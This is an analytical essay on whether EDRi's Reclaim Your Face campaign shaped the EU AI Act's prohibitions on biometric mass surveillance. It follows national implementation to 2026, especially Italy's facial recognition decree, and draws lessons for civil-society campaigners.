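A more practical objection is that an exception for rare emergencies gives the authorities a reason to build a permanent system, which they can later use for other purposes if the law changes. Police cannot search a city for an abducted child within the hour unless somebody has already connected the cameras and trained the operators. The campaign can make this argument without showing that every search for a kidnapped child is disproportionate. But the argument depends on a prediction about governments, which the national laws of 2025 and 2026 have begun to test.

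### Did the campaign put a ban on the agenda?

EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses* claims a good deal of credit for the Commission's proposal. Its main evidence is that the 2020 White Paper contained no prohibitions and the proposal contained four. EDRi writes that a number of Commission staff have said, publicly and privately, that Article 5 would not exist without civil society's campaigning, including the attention the citizens' initiative attracted. It also quotes a member of Vestager's staff on the influence of NGOs: "I would not have imagined this a year ago."

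This testimony is relevant because the officials were close to the drafting. But EDRi, the organisation it credits, reports it second-hand. EDRi does not name the officials or reproduce the public statements it mentions, and the one direct quotation concerns the proposal in general. Officials may also be generous about the influence of a group they expect to keep dealing with.

The campaign was probably not the source of the idea. The Commission had considered a moratorium on facial recognition in early 2020, months before Reclaim Your Face launched, and the citizens' initiative had been open for only nine weeks when the proposal appeared. EDRi had been asking for a ban since May 2020, and Access Now had pressed for binding rules as a member of the Commission's expert group on AI. There is therefore better evidence that these organisations had influence over several years than that the campaign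 they created did.

An outside account, Smuha's (2025) *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, supports the broader claim. It gives three reasons why the Commission moved from ethical guidelines to binding law: the legal gaps its expert group identified, civil society's demands, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Smuha is explaining why the EU has an AI law at all, not why that law contains prohibitions.

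EDRi also recognised its own language in the proposal, such as "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". This is weak evidence that it influenced the ban, since officials can borrow a group's vocabulary without adopting its demands. The GDPR already referred to the monitoring of a "publicly accessible area", and several of EDRi's other examples concern discrimination or access to services.

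EDRi reports that 116 MEPs, about one in six, wrote a letter supporting its open letter, but they asked for red lines and protection of fundamental rights in general. On the eve of the proposal, 40 MEPs called specifically for a ban on facial recognition and other biometrics in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. EDRi also describes the 283 MEPs who backed the campaign in a "key vote" as almost half of the Parliament, but they were 40% of its 705 members.

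By June 2023 a majority of MEPs supported a full ban on live identification, and the campaign can reasonably claim to have helped. In spring 2022 its members met both MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and 53 organisations signed an open letter. Tudorache then promised to table amendments for a more comprehensive ban. Reclaim Your Face celebrated this in an article as a result of its actions, but the same article attributes the promise to the views he had heard from colleagues in most of the political groups. The campaign may have persuaded those colleagues, but others may have too.

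The EU's data protection authorities are the most obvious alternative source of influence. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly called for a much wider ban than the Commission had proposed. MEPs could cite these official bodies without appearing to side with activists. The European Economic and Social Committee and organisations with their own campaigns, such as Amnesty, also asked for more prohibitions. García Majado concludes that groups including EDRi and Access Now played an important role in safeguarding rights, but does not try to separate their influence from that of the authorities.

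### Did it change the final law?

In 2022 the campaign made five demands. It wanted the ban to cover private as well as public actors, to include identification after the event, and to have no exceptions. It also wanted a stop to discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation, and action on emotion recognition. The Parliament's text met most of these demands. The final Act rejected the first three, apart from a rule against untargeted searches after the event, and partly met the last two. It bans systems that infer characteristics such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data, with exceptions for some police uses, and it bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in policing or at borders.

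The outcome looks better when compared with the Commission's proposal. The sentence threshold for suspects' offences rose from three years to four, and live use now requires an impact assessment, which ECNL credits to two years of advocacy by EDRi's partners. García Majado traces the new bans on categorisation, emotion recognition and scraping facial images to the Parliament's amendments. The ban on scraping has no exceptions and targets the method behind Clearview AI's search engine. Coalition members' complaints against Clearview may have helped draw lawmakers' attention to the practice. These additions are the most plausible signs that the campaign influenced the final law, though it did not win its central demand, an end to mass scanning in public.

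*What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University (Lake, 2026), suggests why some demands lasted longer than others. Lake examined 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations submitted to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Lake used keyword rules to sort the papers' sentences by theme, then grouped organisations with similar priorities into six "coalitions". NGOs supplied 43.5% of the papers in the rights-oriented coalition, while companies and business associations supplied about 70% of those in the industry-oriented one. Lake then compared each coalition's priorities with the White Paper and the final Act.

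The positions of all six coalitions resembled the Act less than the White Paper. The similarity fell least for the coalitions concerned with technical governance and most for those concerned with industry and innovation, with the rights-oriented coalition in between. Lake concludes that demands survived if officials could turn them into enforceable duties and procedures, while broad appeals to values or economic strategy faded. The Act placed more emphasis than the White Paper on prohibitions and controls on biometric surveillance.

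If Lake is right, asking for a ban was a sensible tactic. "Do not identify people in public" is easier to write into law than "respect human dignity", although a list of exceptions with a court procedure is just as easy to write. Lake acknowledges that the thesis measures correspondence, not cause, so the same results could have occurred without any lobbying. The consultation also took place before Reclaim Your Face existed. The keyword method is crude enough that it classed a sentence merely naming the Catalan Competition Authority as a belief about markets.

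On 21 May 2024 the Center for AI and Digital Policy Europe named EDRi its Europe AI Policy Leader in Civil Society, specifically for Reclaim Your Face. The award reflects the campaign's reputation among other campaigners but doesn't measure its effect. In announcing the award, EDRi (2024) spoke of representing "over a million people" who want a ban, but did not explain the figure, which is far above the initiative's signature count.

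### A ban "full of holes" and a precedent

The campaign's verdict that May was mixed. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Ella Jakubowska, by then EDRi's head of policy, called the bans "full of holes". She argued that the Act legitimises practices that can never be compatible with fundamental rights, and that it takes a step towards legalising live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed. But she welcomed the principle in the Act that some AI systems are incompatible with a democratic society and must be banned, which industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted.

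Both judgements can be true, because a law can establish that bans are possible while making a particular ban weak. The charge that the Act legitimises surveillance is stronger politically than legally. Article 5 does not authorise any police force to use live identification, and it leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact. A country that passes no law allowing live identification keeps a complete ban on police use. But a minister who wants the technology can now copy a list of acceptable purposes into a bill and describe the result as complying with European standards.

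Later events give some support to the claim about precedent. In 2026 the EU added prohibitions on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, so lawmakers have treated Article 5 as a list they can extend. They agreed, however, to frame the new bans narrowly to spare harmless systems (Council of the EU, 2026). Few governments have a use for such material, so these bans were probably easier to agree on than a ban on a police tool. Enforcement has been slow. A year after the original prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

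The rule on live identification is a poor precedent for the campaign's argument because its exceptions depend on weighing public benefits against risks. The campaigners said lawmakers should not do this with a practice incompatible with rights. The ban on scraping facial images is closer to a true red line, because no purpose makes the practice lawful. Jakubowska seems to have seen the danger of treating the Act as a model, since she told Computer Weekly that it should not become a global blueprint, weeks before she praised the precedent. Other governments could still adopt the principle that some AI uses should be banned and write stronger rules than the EU did.

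## 2024 to December 2026: national police laws and the lessons drawn

The AI Act lets each member state decide whether its police may use live facial recognition in public places. After 2024 the campaign therefore had to work in up to 27 countries to stop governments from using the Act's exceptions to permit it. Italy has since used those exceptions to legalise live identification by the police, though its government first dropped a plan to store a biometric template of everyone who entered certain places and events.

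### The plan after the Act

Article 5 lets member states adopt stricter rules than the Act, but not looser ones. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for activists by Ella Jakubowska, bases its strategy on that freedom. EDRi thinks the best outcome is a national law that bans anyone from using remote biometric identification, whether live or after the fact. The guide includes a sentence that sympathetic lawmakers could add to a bill.

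A simpler option is to prevent any authorising law from passing, because live police use stays illegal without one. This also avoids the risk of a bill to ban it being weakened in negotiations. But a later government could introduce an authorising law at any time, and a statutory ban would be harder to undo. EDRi expected Germany and Austria to be the most receptive to a full ban. Austria's government had called the Act's exceptions "too far-reaching" just before the member states approved it.

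The guide lists fallback demands for countries that legislate anyway. A state can adopt one exception instead of all three, or raise the sentence threshold for suspects' offences from four years to six. It can also remove less urgent offences such as drug trafficking, require court approval, and delete the emergency procedure that lets officers start before seeking approval. EDRi hoped that enough of these conditions would amount to a ban in practice.

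The guide also suggests ways to read the exceptions narrowly. Police may use a live system only to "confirm the identity" of a specifically targeted person. Drawing on the legal scholar Douwe Korff, EDRi reasonably argues that the police must therefore already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out speculative searches. EDRi's argument that a scan of a public place can never be "targeted" goes too far, because the exceptions would then permit nothing. A court is unlikely to conclude that lawmakers wrote them, with a detailed approval procedure, for no purpose.

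EDRi urged groups to influence the Commission's guidelines on how to interpret the prohibitions. The Commission issued the guidelines in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts, so disputes over words like "targeted" will stay open until the EU's Court of Justice settles them.

Complaints and lawsuits remain possible even where a government has authorised live use. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act, or to the data protection authority under the Law Enforcement Directive, the police counterpart of the GDPR. According to EDRi, no data protection authority in the EU had expressly allowed the police to use live identification. National courts, the Court of Justice or the Strasbourg court could also strike down an authorising law, and a ruling based on European law would help campaigners in other countries.

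The guide is less reliable on private companies. It treats remote identification by anyone other than the police as already prohibited, based on a recital in the Act, but the recital only states that data protection authorities have issued prohibition decisions under the GDPR. A person complaining about a supermarket's cameras can cite those decisions, but the supermarket can still argue that its case is different.

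### A longer wait for the rules on recorded footage

EDRi expected the Act's conditions on post identification to apply from about mid-2026. It also claimed that police could not use such systems until their country had updated its laws, so the practice was "de-facto banned" in the meantime. Events in Italy contradict this second claim. In March 2026 the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network of Italian civil-society groups that includes the campaign's co-founder Hermes Center, described post identification as the only form of the technology then usable there.

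The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so the earlier one applies to police facial recognition.

Until December 2027, the Act does not require police to seek approval to search recorded footage, and its rule against untargeted searches does not apply. Police must still comply with national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, which allow complaints but set out no comparable approval procedure. The delay also affects live systems. Article 5 already limits their use, but the requirement that biometric systems pass an outside assessment is one of the delayed high-risk duties. EDRi had planned to use that requirement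 against police deployments from 2026.

The same amendment that gave police forces more time before their duties begin also added sexual deepfakes to the list of bans. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, had begun to apply that month, less than two years after the first prohibitions in Article 5. In *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, Padella (2026) points out the paradox that Brussels was criticising Italy's plans for facial recognition just after weakening the Act itself.

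### What national governments did

Police in Sweden planned to use live identification in Malmö in autumn 2026. In Germany, where EDRi had hoped for a full ban, a federal police law was before the Bundestag in July. Austria's data protection authority found a police use of retrospective identification unlawful. This finding supports EDRi's advice to rely on data protection law while the AI Act's conditions are pending.

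Italy went from a moratorium to permission within a year. Parliament had suspended facial recognition in public places in 2021, and in early 2026 it extended the suspension to the end of 2027. Under the suspension, private businesses may not install such systems, and the police need a favourable opinion from the data protection authority unless they are working for the courts. Riccardo Magi, an MP of the small liberal party +Europa, proposed the amendment that extended it. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali called its own work "fundamental" to the extension but offers no other evidence of how much it contributed.

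By then the government already had the power to write new rules, because Italy's general law on AI, passed in September 2025, had delegated the regulation of police AI to the cabinet. Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali's *La legge delega apre a scenari di iper controllo governativo* (2025), published the day the law passed, predicted increasingly insistent attempts to introduce biometric surveillance. The cabinet sent its draft decree, Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), to parliament on 24 June 2026. The draft is presented as an adaptation of Italian law to the AI Act, although the Act does not oblige any country to authorise live identification.

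Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer who gave evidence to parliament, distinguishes three schemes in the draft. This table follows Micozzi (2026), in *Relazione per l'audizione*:

| Scheme in the June draft | Purpose | Who approves each use | Whose faces are in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, for prevention (article 8) | Stop a serious threat, or find missing people and victims | Public prosecutor | People the police are looking for |
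| Live, in criminal cases (article 13) | Find suspects and fugitives in listed serious offences, or victims | Judge | People sought in the investigation |
| Post, at places and events (article 10) | Identify a suspect after an offence | Nobody | Everyone who entered |

Together, the two live schemes used all three of the AI Act's exceptions. Approval would last up to 15 days, and the draft set no limit on renewals. In an emergency, the police could start a preventive search after telling the prosecutor by phone. They then had 24 hours to send a formal request, and the prosecutor had another 24 to decide, so a search could run for 48 hours before anyone outside the police had approved it.

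The third scheme provoked the strongest objections. Cameras at the entrance would turn each visitor's face into a template and store it with the name and seat number from the ticket. If somebody committed an offence, the police could compare the suspect's face with the stored templates. Micozzi argued that the intrusion happens when the system creates and stores the template, even if nobody runs a comparison. He proposed instead keeping the ordinary video for a short time and creating templates only of suspects, after an offence.

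A similar system had already operated at Rome's Olimpico stadium. The investigative outlet IrpiMedia obtained documents showing that the system kept images for seven days alongside ticket data, so that software could compare a wanted face with those of all spectators. In a 2014 test there, a company reportedly scanned 22,000 fans to identify five people of interest. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, assured senators that the system met privacy requirements. Within about three months, the data protection authority had objected and the ministry had stopped using the system.

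The draft also left important technical choices to the interior ministry. Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali objected in its *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell'ambito del parere sull'A.G. n. 418* (2026) that the ministry would set the threshold at which live systems report a match. A looser threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. The network wanted such choices in the law itself, where parliament could examine them.

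At the end of July, a Commission spokesperson said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces "is a prohibited practice" under the Act, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The statement left out the exceptions, but it embarrassed the government, which was presenting its decree as compliance with EU law. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reports that on 30 July the Chamber of Deputies halted its vote after criticism from the opposition. The governing parties Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia also disagreed with each other.

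The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. The main change, Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, is that cameras in squares and stadiums and at marches may record, but the system may not process faces in advance. The police can apply facial recognition to the recordings only after an offence, to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, and must delete the recordings after seven days. If there is no offence, nobody's face becomes a template, which is a real gain for the people in the crowd. After an offence, the software may still have to process many bystanders' faces, depending on how the police run the comparison.

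The live schemes changed less. Ministers announced a "double check" by prosecutor and judge, but the June draft already divided approvals between the two. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), citing another newspaper, reports that the procedure for preventive searches stayed the same, including the provision for starting in an emergency. Critics wanted a judge to approve these searches too, because a prosecutor represents one side in a criminal case. The police must delete what they collect without approval, but there is an exception, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* calls its scope imprecise. In the June draft, the exception covered material the police lawfully obtained on some other basis.

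The text became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (NT+ Diritto, 2026). A day later, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) announced a "deployment" in the trade press. The decree certainly permits the technology's use, but this does not prove that any camera was matching faces that week. The draft required an impact assessment before use and a ministerial decree on accuracy. It is also unclear how the new decree fits with the moratorium, which the network had said would last until Italy adopted a comprehensive law on the subject.

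Italy largely confirms EDRi's fear that governments would treat the exceptions as a blueprint. The draft copied all of the Act's permitted purposes and added no stricter limits on them, although the Act allowed it to. But the Act also restrained the government by giving the Commission grounds to intervene and ruling out face databases scraped from the internet. Italian police had acquired a live system before the Act existed, so without an EU law the government might have legalised the technology anyway, perhaps on looser terms.

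### Lessons for campaigners

In 2024, EDRi's guide advised groups to survey each country's rules, and its government's appetite for change, before any bill appeared. This early work mattered in Italy because once parliament had delegated the subject in September 2025, it could give an opinion on the decree but could not rewrite it. The cabinet approved the decree only 41 days after the draft arrived. The network had warned of the danger, but only on the day the delegation passed, when the best opportunity to prevent it had gone. EDRi also suggests delay as a tactic, but it gained very little here because the cabinet acted five days after the Chamber halted its vote.

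The guide's part on post identification, the type of scheme that caused the most trouble in Italy, is unfinished and still carries the note "Coming July/August 2024". The network's submission and Micozzi's evidence filled the gap with detailed legal and technical analysis. A campaign that wins a law in Brussels has to keep funding this kind of expertise for years afterwards, when public attention has moved on.

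Coordination helped the Italian groups respond quickly. The network grew from six organisations in March 2026 to ten in July. The newcomers included Antigone, which works on prisoners' rights, and Italiani Senza Cittadinanza, a movement of people who grew up in Italy without citizenship. Their members have particular reason to worry about police errors and can speak about policing from experience, which digital rights specialists often cannot. It is hard to tell whether they changed any minister's mind. The objections that visibly moved the government came from Brussels and from within its own majority.

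Local cases such as the Olimpico make an abstract clause easier to understand. A football fan may not care about "biometric templates", but will understand that the stadium keeps a picture of each spectator with their ticket details for a week. Victories in such cases can be temporary. The data protection authority got the Olimpico system suspended under existing law, but a year later the government drafted a law that would have allowed much the same design.

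EDRi also recommends monitoring how the police use their powers, with help from journalists and regulators. This will be difficult in Italy, where the network says the authorities have repeatedly invoked state secrecy against its requests for information about facial recognition. It asked for an annual report to parliament with error rates and the offences involved. Such a report would be more useful to campaigners than another general right to complain, because people cannot complain about a scan they never learn of.

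An opposing lesson is that a campaign demanding a total ban may have less influence over the exceptions. Lawmakers who have decided to allow a technology have little reason to consult people who reject it altogether. The Italian outcome gives this some support. The network asked parliament to delete articles 8 and 10, but the government kept both. The network also listed fallback demands, as EDRi advises, but the government kept the emergency start and left marches within the scheme for events. Micozzi, who accepted that the decree could become a sound basis for police use of AI, had proposed almost exactly the change the cabinet made to article 10.

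That match does not prove that Micozzi persuaded anyone. The cabinet was under pressure from the Commission and Forza Italia, and may have found the same compromise without him. The network's opposition may have helped make a compromise necessary. But its paper offered a weak fallback. If parliament refused to delete article 10, the network's main alternative was to exempt demonstrations, which would have left the faces of football fans and concert-goers on file. Micozzi's alternative protected everyone in the crowd and still gave the police a way to identify a suspect, so a minister seeking a compromise could adopt it. The network could have proposed the same thing as its second choice without giving up its demand for a ban.
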